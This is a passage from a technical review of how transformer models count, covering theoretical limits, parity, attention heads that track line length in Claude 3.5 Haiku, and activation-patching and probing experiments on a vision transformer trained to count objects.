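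Every item should have the same influence on a count wherever it stands, so a causal model has to learn attention weights that compensate for the unequal routes. Barbero and colleagues found the asymmetry that their analysis suggests when they tested Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model from Google. The model could name a zero at the start of a string of ones more easily than a zero at the end, where it began to fail at about 300 digits. But the bound is only an upper limit on influence, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed. A trained model can put a large weight on the last token, so that token's information may still be preserved despite having fewer routes.

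### More symbols than dimensions

The difficulty also depends on how many different symbols can occur. The histogram construction needs orthogonal embeddings, so the vocabulary size $m$ cannot exceed the embedding dimension $d$. With more than $d$ symbols, some embeddings overlap, and copies of one symbol add to the apparent count of another.

Yehudai and colleagues use the Welch bound to show that there is a minimum overlap. If $m\ge 2d$ and the embeddings have length one, some pair has a dot product of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in absolute value. For $d=64$ this is 0.089. In a sequence of 100 tokens with 50 copies of each symbol in that pair, the histogram then gives about $50+50\times0.089=54.4$ for one of them, or 45.6 if the dot product is negative.

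For such half-and-half sequences the error is at least

$$\frac{n}{2\sqrt{2d-1}}$$

For a model with fixed $d$, this worst-case error grows in proportion to the sequence length $n$. Yehudai and colleagues state it as order $\sqrt n$ because their proof sets $n=d$. If the 100 tokens were instead random symbols whose overlaps with the counted one were $+1/8$ or $-1/8$ with equal chance, most of the error would cancel and its typical size would be 1.25.

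CountAttend, which gives high attention scores only to matching tokens, tolerates overlap much better. If no two different embeddings have a dot product above $J$, a score scale of

$$T>\frac{\ln(2n)}{1-J}$$

keeps the error from non-matching tokens below one half. For 100 tokens and $J=0.5$, $T$ must exceed 10.6. Random embeddings have small enough overlaps when $d$ is a modest multiple of $\log m$, so this construction needs far fewer dimensions than symbols.

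Its difficulty lies in the feed-forward layer, which has to turn the weight $1/c$ into the count $c$. Yehudai and colleagues state that the number of hidden units must grow in proportion to $n$, but in their proof they wrongly assume that a single straight segment cannot give values that round correctly for four neighbouring counts. The line $16.7-70x$ does this for seven to ten, giving 6.7, 7.95, 8.92 and 9.7 at the weights 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10.

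A straight line between the points for counts $a$ and $b$ rises above the curve $1/x$ by at most $(\sqrt b-\sqrt a)^2$. Lowering the line by half that amount halves the maximum error, so rounding gives the correct count as long as $\sqrt b-\sqrt a<1$. Ten segments are enough for every count from 1 to 100, and the required width grows with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. The curve's steepness is a more serious obstacle. Near a count of 100, an error of 0.0001 in the weight shifts the result by one.

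### A bound for deep models

Both constructions use one layer. For models with $L$ layers and $H$ heads, Yehudai and colleagues consider sequences of $N$ identical tokens followed by the token to be counted. If the last token matches the others, its count is $N$ higher than if it does not. Now choose two symbols whose embeddings are very close together. The two sequences then look nearly the same to the model, which has to magnify a tiny difference into a difference of $N$. They derive this lower bound on the worst error:

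$$\frac N2-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

Here $R$ limits the length of the embeddings, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how much the value matrices and feed-forward layers can magnify a difference. The denominator comes from a packing argument. Among $m$ points in a ball of radius $R$, at least two must lie within $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ of each other. More symbols make $m^{1/d}$ larger, which shrinks the second term and raises the bound. The paper's commentary incorrectly describes $m^{1/d}$ as approaching 1 when the vocabulary grows.

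The packing argument is informative only when the embeddings are extremely crowded. With 10,000 symbols in four dimensions, two embeddings must lie within $0.22R$ of each other. But any two points in the ball are already within $2R$, so the argument gives a tighter bound only when the number of symbols $m$ exceeds $2^d$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. For $d=64$, that would take more than $10^{19}$ symbols. The theorem therefore does not show that deep models fail when the vocabulary merely exceeds the embedding dimension. The magnification requirement does apply at ordinary sizes. If the answers range up to $N$ and the embeddings stay within a fixed ball, the network's magnification has to grow with $N$.

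### What trained models do

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols and embeddings of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. They compared each model's error with that of always guessing the average count. The models easily beat this baseline when the vocabulary was small. Their error rose steadily as symbols were added and reached the baseline once the vocabulary size was well above the embedding dimension. Models with 64 dimensions stayed below the baseline at larger vocabularies than the others did.

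This fits the idea of crowded embeddings, but a steady rise is weaker evidence for a threshold at $m=d$ than the sharp transition the paper's abstract describes. With $d=64$ and sequences of 100 tokens, extra layers and heads reduced the error, but it still rose to the baseline as the vocabulary grew. A solution like CountAttend exists at these sizes, so the models failed because training did not find it. Each model trained for 3,000 steps, and longer training might have given a different result.

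Longer sequences caused a more abrupt failure. A model trained on 50-token sequences with 32 symbols made much larger errors as soon as the test sequences exceeded 50 tokens. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested the same kind of generalisation by having models number each letter in a row of identical letters (1, 2, 3 and so on). Two-layer models with suitable position embeddings scored 100% on counts up to 50, their training range, but 0% on counts from 51 to 100.

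Compression can't be the whole explanation, because the same researchers removed much of the failure by changing the training data. They added a second letter that the models learned to count up to 100, while the first letter still stopped at 50. This exposed the models to the larger number words and longer sequences. Two-layer models then counted the first letter from 51 to 100 with 76–100% accuracy, depending on the position embeddings. On the original task, models without position embeddings had scored only 2% even within the training range. That is one position in 50, as one would expect when every position averages identical vectors.

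Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini. Each model was given an array of 5 to 30 numbers and had to output immediately how often one of them occurred. Gemma and Llama became much less accurate as the arrays grew. Qwen and Phi, which had more mathematics, code or synthetic logic problems in their training data, made far smaller errors, though their errors also grew with array length.

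These arrays used only two, four or eight different numbers, far fewer than the models' embedding dimensions, so a shortage of orthogonal directions cannot explain the errors. The gap between models with broadly similar architectures suggests that training data has a large effect. Each setting was tested on only ten arrays, so the results show the broad trend more reliably than the size of each difference.

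Letting Gemma 2 reason in writing did not solve the problem. For an array with 11 ones, the model wrote a short program, made up the program's output and answered 10. For another array, it listed the items one by one but inserted an extra 2, which turned a count of six into seven.

### The most frequent element

Counting the most frequent symbol is harder because the question doesn't specify which symbol that is. Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit for one-layer models by turning the task into a communication problem called set disjointness. Two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a subset of the numbers 1 to $n$ and want to know whether their subsets overlap. With any deterministic method, they must exchange at least $n$ bits in the worst case.

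Suppose $n=4$, Alice holds {1, 3} and Bob holds {2, 3}. They write their sets as one sequence of eight tokens:

1. For each number in her set, Alice writes a shared token $s_j$. For each other number she writes a private token $y_j$. Her half is $s_1, y_2, s_3, y_4$.
2. Bob does the same with private tokens $z_j$. His half is $z_1, s_2, s_3, z_4$.
3. The token $s_3$ occurs twice, so the highest count is two and the sets overlap. If they had no number in common, every token would occur once.

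A one-layer transformer that finds the highest count would therefore solve set disjointness. Alice and Bob could run it together, because the attention output at the last token is a weighted sum and each of them can compute the part that comes from their own half of the input. Alice only has to send Bob her partial sums, which take about $dhp$ bits for $d$ dimensions, $h$ heads and $p$-bit numbers. So $dhp$ must be at least of order $n$, provided there are enough different symbols. With 64 dimensions, eight heads and 16-bit numbers, $dhp$ is 8,192, so the model must fail on sequences much longer than that. A larger feed-forward layer does not help, because it receives only the attention output.

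The argument fails for a model with two layers. In the first layer, every token can gather information, so simulating that layer would require Alice to send partial sums for each of Bob's positions. Each $s_j$ in the second half can attend to any copy of itself in the first half and mark itself as a repeat. In the second layer, the last token only has to check for a mark. More generally, the first layer can count every token's matches and the second can select the largest count.

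Three-layer models in the training experiments still barely beat the baseline on this task, even with only 16 symbols, 50 tokens and up to 64 dimensions. Crowding doesn't explain the poor result, because 16 symbols can have orthogonal embeddings in 64 dimensions. The one-layer limit doesn't explain it either, because these models have three layers.

### Parity

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, so a count that is off by one always gives the wrong parity. For majority, the model only has to determine whether the ones outnumber the zeros, so a small counting error matters only near a tie.

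*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that changing one token in a long input has little effect on a transformer's output. If the attention scores are bounded, each softmax weight is at most a constant divided by $n$, the input length. The changed token can therefore alter the vectors at other positions by only order $1/n$, and this rate holds for any fixed number of layers. But flipping any bit of a binary string reverses its parity (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s). As the input grows, the model's outputs for odd and even strings become increasingly similar, and its predictions approach chance.

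The proof assumes that layers cannot magnify small differences without limit, but layer normalisation can. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalisation to make its predictions as confident as desired. The architecture can therefore represent parity, but finding such a solution through training remains difficult.

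*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty with average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority has about 8, because flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other 100 are tied. Average sensitivity grows with the string length $n$ for parity and with $\sqrt n$ for majority.

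When sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, even tiny random changes to a transformer's parameters provably cause large changes in its answers on sufficiently long inputs. Parameter settings that solve parity well are therefore surrounded by settings that perform badly, and training has to hit a good one almost exactly. The result does not imply that majority is similarly hard to learn.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured their sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the parameters altered the outputs. Sharpness rose with length for parity, while for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In parity runs on 25 bits, it jumped when the error fell to zero. They discarded runs that had not converged, so these measurements describe the solutions, not how often training finds them.

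Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found the same contrast in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. Their small transformers learned majority, and some trained on inputs of at most 32 bits still solved it at 256. They failed to learn parity even on eight-bit strings. After training on 65,536 examples, they got only 49.7–59.1% of those examples right, although only 256 different eight-bit strings exist. The failure on training examples indicates a problem with optimisation. Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to long inputs, and some of Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity, so the failure at eight bits probably also depends on the architecture and training settings.

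Parity is much easier when a model writes down the parity after each bit, because each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with these intermediate steps, even at lengths of around 300. Without reasoning, the pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed at both majority and parity on 128 bits. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, solved both with reasoning.

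### Several heads with different ranges

A model can also extend its counting range within a single pass by combining heads that cover different counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model needs the number of characters since the last newline, but its tokens vary in length and are not labelled with their character counts.

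The newline serves as the reference token. Gurnee and colleagues first describe a simplified head that puts all its attention on the newline at the start of a line. Each later token takes a share $\alpha$, so after $j$ tokens the newline has $1-\alpha j$ left. If the newline contributes nothing to the output and every other token contributes a vector proportional to its length in characters, the output is $\alpha$ times the number of characters. With $\alpha=0.1$ and tokens of 5, 4 and 6 characters, the output is 1.5. These equal steps avoid compression, but the newline has no attention left after $1/\alpha$ tokens, which is ten in this example.

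The real heads divide up the line instead. Each one attends to the newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the switch comes at a different point for each head. One head in the first layer works roughly as follows:

1. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the newline. Its output then favours counts of 5 to 20 characters.
2. As the line continues, its attention moves to the preceding four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40.
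3. It corrects this estimate by token length. Short tokens shift it towards 10 to 35 characters, and long tokens shift it upwards.

This head barely distinguishes positions late in a long line, but others switch later and cover that range. Five heads in the first layer accounted for 93% of the variance in the character count. Eleven heads in the first two layers accounted for 97%, because those in the second layer refine the first layer's estimate.

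Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In this space, successive counts lie along a twisting curve. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay similar in length, whereas a straight line would require either very long vectors for large counts or very small steps between neighbours. In the first layer, each head's output varies along almost a single direction, so the model needs to sum the outputs of several heads to form the curve.

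The model still represents larger counts somewhat more coarsely than smaller ones. The researchers identified ten features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to particular ranges of counts, and those ranges widen as the count grows. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

A linear probe could also predict the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model does not store the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the curve by removing the subspace that contains it. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

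They then changed the model's representation of the character count in one prompt. The line had reached 42 of its 50 allowed characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. This is activation patching with averages in place of a single source run. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses this representation.

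The model also combines several other heads to compare the count with the line width. One gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. Two more respond most strongly to changes at other distances, and the sum of all three outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range.

Because the mechanism depends on a reference token, it is also easy to disrupt. The string "@@" marks the start of a section in records of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

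## Patching and probing a vision transformer trained to count

Hand-built constructions show how attention can produce a count, but not where a trained vision model holds it between input and answer. Huang and Chang looked for the count in the model behind the example scene, ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer that represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. They patched activations between 20 pairs of images and compared the results with those of their linear probes. At several depths, the tokens from which a probe could decode the count were not the ones that changed the answer when patched.

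### Six copies between one object and two

The two-object experiments use one image with two objects, A and B, and another with only A. The model outputs "two" for the first image and "one" for the second. Each experiment copies activations from one run into the other at B's cell, A's cell or the CLS token. If the object is a bar, the experiment copies its three tokens instead of a single cell. Copying in both directions at each location makes six experiments. The measure is the difference between the logits for "two" and "one".

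Two simple hypotheses help in reading the results. Under a purely local code, each object token records only that its own cell contains an object, and the last layers add up these records. Under a shared total, each object token already holds the number of objects in the whole image, and the CLS token averages the totals it finds at the object tokens. Before the count has reached the CLS token, the two hypotheses predict these answers:

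| Copied activation | Receiving run | Local code | Shared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's object token | One object | 2 | 1.5 |
| Background token from B's cell | Two objects | 1 | 2 |
| A's object token | One object | 1 | 2 |
| A's object token | Two objects | 2 | 1.5 |
| CLS token | One object | 1 | 1 |
| CLS token | Two objects | 2 | 2 |

A prediction of 1.5 means the CLS token averages a total of one with a total of two, so the logit difference should be about halfway.

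At the input, copying B's token into the one-object run must change the answer to two, as with the bar in the example scene. Copying object tokens still had a strong effect in the middle layers but none at the end.

The reverse copy puts the background token from B's cell into the two-object run. At the input, this deletes B, so the answer must fall to one. At deeper layers, the result depends on whether information about B has already spread to other tokens. If A's token also records that there are two objects, replacing B's token doesn't remove all the evidence of B.

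Copying A's token onto A's cell in the other run doesn't change the visible objects, so under a local code it should have no effect at any depth. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer token, the count changed, so the vector at A must have picked up information about B through attention. This is the most informative of the six results because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

Copying in both directions tests sufficiency and necessity, as in the logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use. If evidence from either object token is enough for the later layers, only the copy into the one-object run has an effect, whereas if the later layers require evidence from both, only the copy into the two-object run does. The averaging in the table gives a full effect in one direction and half an effect in the other. The sizes of the two effects therefore help show how later layers combine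 the object tokens.

Copying the CLS token began to matter only in the last layers, in line with both hypotheses.

Twenty pairs are enough to detect large effects like these, but not to rank neighbouring layers. A patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model, which is hard to rule out. Suppose the difference is −5 in the one-object run and +5 in the two-object run. A patch that wipes out all information about the number leaves the difference near 0, a normalised score of 0.5. A genuine shift towards two could produce the same score.

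### What the probes could decode

Set beside the patching results, the probes give this picture:

| Depth | Object tokens, probe accuracy | Object tokens, effect of copying | CLS token, probe accuracy | CLS token, effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | About 10% (chance) | Full for B, none for A | About 10% (chance) | None |
| Middle layers | Weak | Strong | Above 90% | Little |
| Last layers | Above 90% | None | Above 90% | Strong |

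The input row and the lack of any effect from object tokens after layer 12 both follow from the architecture. A probe on the CLS token should also succeed at that point, because the model's own head gets every test image right from the same vector. The other entries are findings about this model.

The middle row looks paradoxical. How can an object token change the answer if a probe can hardly decode the count from it?

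Part of the explanation may be that the probe has a harder task than the patch. The patch only has to carry the difference between one object and two, in a scene that is otherwise unchanged, while the probe has to distinguish ten counts across many different scenes. Suppose A's token records only whether the image contains any other object. That separates one from two perfectly, so copying the token could have its full effect. A probe on the same token would get every one-object image right and could only guess among the other nine counts. Its accuracy would be

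$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot 1+\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac19=20\%$$

The token would then be weakly decodable and strongly causal without contradiction. A probe trained only to distinguish one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

Weak probe accuracy in the middle layers could also partly reflect a shortage of images. The probes had 750 training images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector. With so few examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels, even through patterns that don't carry over to new images. The vectors at object tokens also vary with the object's position and shape, which patching holds constant but a probe has to learn to ignore. In addition, the probes used only one object token from each image, so they would miss a count spread over several tokens.

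The high accuracies are more reliable. With 250 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the middle-layer CLS token and the late object tokens clearly contain the count.

The same mismatch occurs outside vision. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines models trained on strings of balanced brackets, where nesting depth is a kind of running count, the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. Probes could decode this depth and two other quantities from the models, but interventions showed that the three had different causal roles.

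### Local evidence, exchange and late transfer

Huang and Chang explain their results with a three-stage computation. In the early layers, image tokens hold evidence about their own cells. In the middle layers, object tokens exchange information through attention, so each one's vector comes to depend on the others. In the last layers, attention transfers the result to the CLS token. The effect of copying A's token is evidence for the exchange, and the late effect of copying the CLS token is evidence for the transfer.

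Models trained for ordinary image classification show a similar pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector entering each part of a layer with the length of the vector that part added. In a ViT-B/32, the same architecture as the counting model, the CLS token hardly changed in the first few layers and changed rapidly in the later ones, while the image tokens did the reverse. Most of the late change to the CLS token came from the feed-forward layers, which can only process information that attention has already brought into the token.

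Other researchers kept the CLS token out of the early layers altogether. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used a ViT-B/16, which has the same number of layers but smaller cells, on the photographs of the ImageNet benchmark. Their experiment went as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 11, the image tokens attended only to one another.
2. The researchers ran the model on the CLS token alone, without an image, to obtain a CLS vector that was the same for every picture.
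3. They inserted this vector at layer 12 and let the last layer run as usual.

Accuracy fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%, so a single layer was enough to transfer most of the information needed for classification, even though the network had never been trained under this restriction.

Training a network this way from the start works even better. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) found in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* that inserting the CLS token later improved accuracy. They argue that the same weights otherwise have to both guide attention between image tokens and summarise the image for the classifier. In their CaiT architecture, the image tokens pass through most of the network without a CLS token. Further layers then update only the CLS token while the image tokens stay fixed, and two such layers were enough for the full benefit. Their best model reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet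 without extra training data.

Good image classification therefore does not require a useful CLS state in the middle layers. Counting could differ, because one part of a picture can reveal that it shows a dog, but a count depends on every object. Repeating Ghiasi and colleagues' intervention on Huang and Chang's counting model would settle the question for that model. If it still counted correctly with a constant CLS vector inserted near the end of the network, it would not need the count that a probe finds in the middle-layer CLS state.

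The exchange between object tokens needs a finer test, such as the path patching described by Heimersheim and Nanda. This method sends a copied activation to only one chosen later component, while all other components receive the original. One could pass A's copied token only to the CLS token. If the answer still changed, A's token would already hold information about B in a form the CLS token can use. If the answer changed only when other image tokens also received the copy, the effect would depend on further processing among the image tokens.

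### Why a copied CLS token loses its effect

In the middle layers, the copy replaces the whole CLS vector, including the count that the probe can decode. The lack of effect must therefore come from what the remaining layers do. If $c_\ell$ is the CLS vector after layer $\ell$ and $u_m$ is what layer $m$ adds to it, the vector at the end of the patched run is

$$c_{12}^{\text{patched}}=c_\ell^{\text{source}}+\sum_{m=\ell+1}^{12}u_m$$

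The updates $u_m$ draw on the image tokens, and those still belong to the target run. Suppose that layers 1 to 6 contribute +0.5 to the final logit difference when there are two objects and −0.5 when there is one, and that layers 7 to 12 contribute +4.5 or −4.5. An ordinary run then ends at +5 or −5. Copying the CLS token after layer 6 from the two-object run into the one-object run gives

$$0.5-4.5=-4$$

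which is a normalised score of 0.1. A probe could still decode the count after layer 6 almost perfectly, because its accuracy depends on how consistently the vectors differ between counts and not on how much that difference contributes to the answer.

In this example, the later layers outweigh the copied count without removing it. They could also cancel it, or the classification head could depend on directions that don't carry the early count. The sum is a simplification, since each update depends partly on the CLS vector. We can't tell from the six copies alone which explanation is right. One further test is to change the CLS vector only along the probe's direction. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing a probe's ridge penalty by how well such changes alter the model's output, rather than by the probe's accuracy.

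There is direct evidence that a vision transformer can replace a patched signal. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained probes to estimate how far the surface in each cell was from the camera, using a ViT-B/16. He took the direction that the probe used at one layer, swapped only that component between 20 pairs of images, and tracked how much of the change the probes at later layers could detect:

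| Layer of the swap | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% |

Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes the distance from the rest of the vector. The swap changed only one of the 768 dimensions, so plenty of the original information remained. After a CLS copy, the counting model also retains the original information, but in the image tokens. However, each layer's probe has its own direction, so some of the decay in Sanghavi's measurements could have occurred because the network moved the signal and the next probe missed it. The measurements also concern the probes' estimates, not the model's final output.

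### Why late object tokens hold an unused count

By the late layers, the count can be decoded from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, although patching those tokens at that depth doesn't change the model's output. Training doesn't directly reward storing the count there, since nothing uses the object tokens after layer 12. It could be a by-product of each layer applying the same weights to every token: the query, key and value matrices that gather the count at the CLS token may also gather it at the object tokens.

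Ghiasi and colleagues took their classifier's head, which had learned to use only the CLS token, and applied it without retraining to each image token from the last layer. Its accuracy averaged 75.75% across token positions and reached 80.16% at the best one, compared with 84.20% on the CLS token. The image tokens therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the image, in a form the head could use.

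Raghu and colleagues obtained a different result. In a ViT-B/32 with a CLS token, probes on single image tokens classified pictures poorly even at the last layer, but they did well in a similar model trained to classify from the average of its image tokens. Differences in training are one likely reason for the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues mostly studied models trained on a different set of labels, and fitted their probes to only ten examples per ImageNet class. The counting model was trained on the same labels that the probe decoded, which encourages its last layers to compute that answer and may have spread it to every token. No experiment here isolates this factor.

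The object tokens might instead copy the count from the CLS token, where a probe can decode it at an earlier layer. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, by Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), shows that image tokens take in content from the CLS token. They studied DINOv2-L/14, a larger vision transformer trained without labels, in which some background tokens develop unusually long vectors and receive much of the CLS token's attention. These background tokens' attention to the CLS token rose first, peaking at a weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their vectors grew sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

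To test whether this order was causal, Ma and colleagues capped the weight that image tokens could put on the CLS token at every layer and redistributed the excess over the other tokens. For the unusual background tokens, the results were:

| Largest allowed weight on CLS | Average vector length | Total attention received from CLS |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 0.216 |
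| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that these tokens become abnormal partly by attending to the CLS token. But it was measured in the vector lengths of background tokens, so it shows only that the CLS token can affect other tokens this way. Applying the same cap to the counting model and training new probes on its late object tokens would separate the two explanations. If the probes could no longer decode the count, the object tokens had been copying it from the CLS token, whereas if they still could, the tokens had gathered it from one another.

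An object token can in principle still affect the answer until the last attention layer has run. But if several object tokens carry the count by then, replacing one leaves the others unchanged. Huang and Chang's patches with three and four objects help to examine this possibility.

### Other vision transformers

Huang and Chang studied a single fine-tuned checkpoint on plain black shapes, and the order in which tokens acquire global information varies between models. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) probes CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with captions, for the class of an ImageNet photograph. The CLS token contained less of this information than the average ordinary image token in the middle layers, and more only in the final layers. In the counting model, the CLS token contains more global information than the object tokens by the middle layers. The task may explain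 the difference. Once earlier layers have marked the objects, a head with uniform attention can add a quantity proportional to their number to the CLS token, while classifying a photograph requires the network to recognise what the objects are.

The late transfer is not universal either. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, a 2025 analysis of DINOv2, the final CLS output of the largest models came mainly from the skip connection, which carries the CLS vector past the attention step unchanged, and much less from attention to the image tokens. If a counting model worked this way, the transfer from the object tokens would have to happen earlier, so copying the CLS token just before the last layer should already have most of its effect.

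## What saturation and redundancy in patching reveal

In the two-object experiments, copying a single middle-layer object token could change the counting model's answer from one to two. When Huang and Chang used three and four objects, the answer again moved towards the source count but in most runs did not reach it. One possible cause of this saturation is redundancy, since tokens that they did not patch may still carry the target's count.

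### Patches with three and four objects

In the four-object experiment, the source image shows a bar and three squares, and the target image shows only the bar. Huang and Chang number the model's 12 layers from 0 to 11.

- Copying the bar raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8, but had no effect at layers 9 to 11.
- Copying the bar and one square gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, 2 at layer 8, and 1 at layers 9 to 11.
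- Copying the bar and any two squares never gave 4.

They did not report a run with the bar and all three squares.

In the three-object experiments, the source image shows a bar and two squares. When the target had only the bar, copying the bar raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8, and copying one square as well still gave 2. When the target had only the two squares, copying both squares raised the answer from 2 to 3, the full source count, at layers 6 to 9. Huang and Chang report the same general patterns across 20 image pairs, but they give layer-by-layer answers only for these examples.

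In two of the runs, the target shows a bar and the copied tokens are those of a bar and one square. The runs differ only in the source image. The answer reaches 3 when the source has four objects, but only 2 when the source has three. The copied vectors must therefore contain information about the rest of the source image.

All these runs take every object token from the source, so the answer can't have fallen short of the source count because an unpatched object token still carried the target's count. Either the background tokens or the CLS token limited the change, or each object token contains only part of the source count.

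### Three rules for combining the tokens

Three simple rules show which explanations the data allow. They are illustrations, not findings, and Huang and Chang did not test them.

Under a *sum of local marks*, each object token adds one to the answer, whichever run it comes from. Under a *mean of equal votes*, the answer is the average over all locations that have an object in the source, where each copied location contributes the source count and each uncopied one contributes the target count. For the bar alone in the four-object experiment, this gives (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. Under the *maximum*, the answer is the highest count that any token carries.

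| Source count | Objects in target | Copied | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bar | Bar | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Bar | Bar, one square | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Two squares | Both squares | 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Bar | Bar | 1 | 1.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Bar | Bar, one square | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Bar | Bar, two squares | 3 | 3.25 | 4 | Below 4 |

The sum is too low in four of the six rows and the maximum is too high in five, so the data exclude both. They also exclude a rule in which the CLS token averages the totals of the object tokens alone, because all the object tokens come from the source and the rule therefore makes the same predictions as the maximum.

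The mean fits roughly. If the model outputs the nearest count, the mean is right in five rows and falls halfway between 2 and 3 in the sixth. But a bar covers three image tokens, and the fit is worse if the mean counts each token separately. The three-object predictions then become 2.2, 2.6 and 2.4, and the last two round to the wrong answer.

Equal votes also have an implausible feature. In the four-object experiment, three of the four voting locations are empty in the target image, and nothing in the target run distinguishes them from the rest of the background. It is more natural to let all the uncopied tokens vote, with weights set by attention. Suppose they have a combined weight of 1 and the copied tokens have a combined weight of $W$. For a source count $s$ and a target count $t$, the prediction is

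$$t+(s-t)\frac{W}{W+1}$$

This has the same form as attention to counted items and a reference token, so each additional copy moves the answer by less. Two very different choices of weights reproduce all six answers. Their predictions for the four-object experiment are:

| Weight of bar | Weight of each square | Bar | Bar, one square | Bar, two squares | Bar, three squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
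| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.24 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 3.14 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.13 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 3.61 |

The last column covers an experiment that Huang and Chang did not report, in which all the object locations are copied. The first choice of weights still predicts an answer of 3, the second predicts 4, and equal votes predict exactly 4. If the answer stays at 3, the next step is to copy the background tokens too. In *Counting Circuits* (2026), copying every image token before layer 15 had a strong effect on a vision-language model's count.

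None of these rules explains why the effect disappears in the last layers. A copy at layer 8 can affect the CLS token only through attention in layers 9 to 11. By then the CLS token has probably already received part of the target's count, which the copy can't remove.

### Why restoring and corrupting disagree

All these runs copy vectors from an image with more objects into one with fewer, which is called restoring. Copying in the opposite direction, called corrupting, can give a different result even for the same token.

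Take again two tokens, A and B, that carry evidence of an extra object, and let the output be 1 for the source's answer and 0 for the target's. The table adds a third rule, averaging, to the OR and AND gates:

| Rule | Neither from source | Only A | Only B | Both | Effect of restoring A | Effect of corrupting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
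| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Corrupting A misses its role under OR, and restoring A misses it under AND. The effect of corrupting minus the effect of restoring is the interaction

$$I=Y_{AB}-Y_A-Y_B+Y_0$$

where the subscripts show which tokens come from the source. It is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for the average. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same formula relates restoring and corrupting for any component of a transformer, with B standing for all the routes that bypass the component.

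Their main example is GPT-2 small, which has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. For one name mover, restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, an interaction of −2.281. Among the model's 144 heads, it ranked first by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the effect of corrupting.

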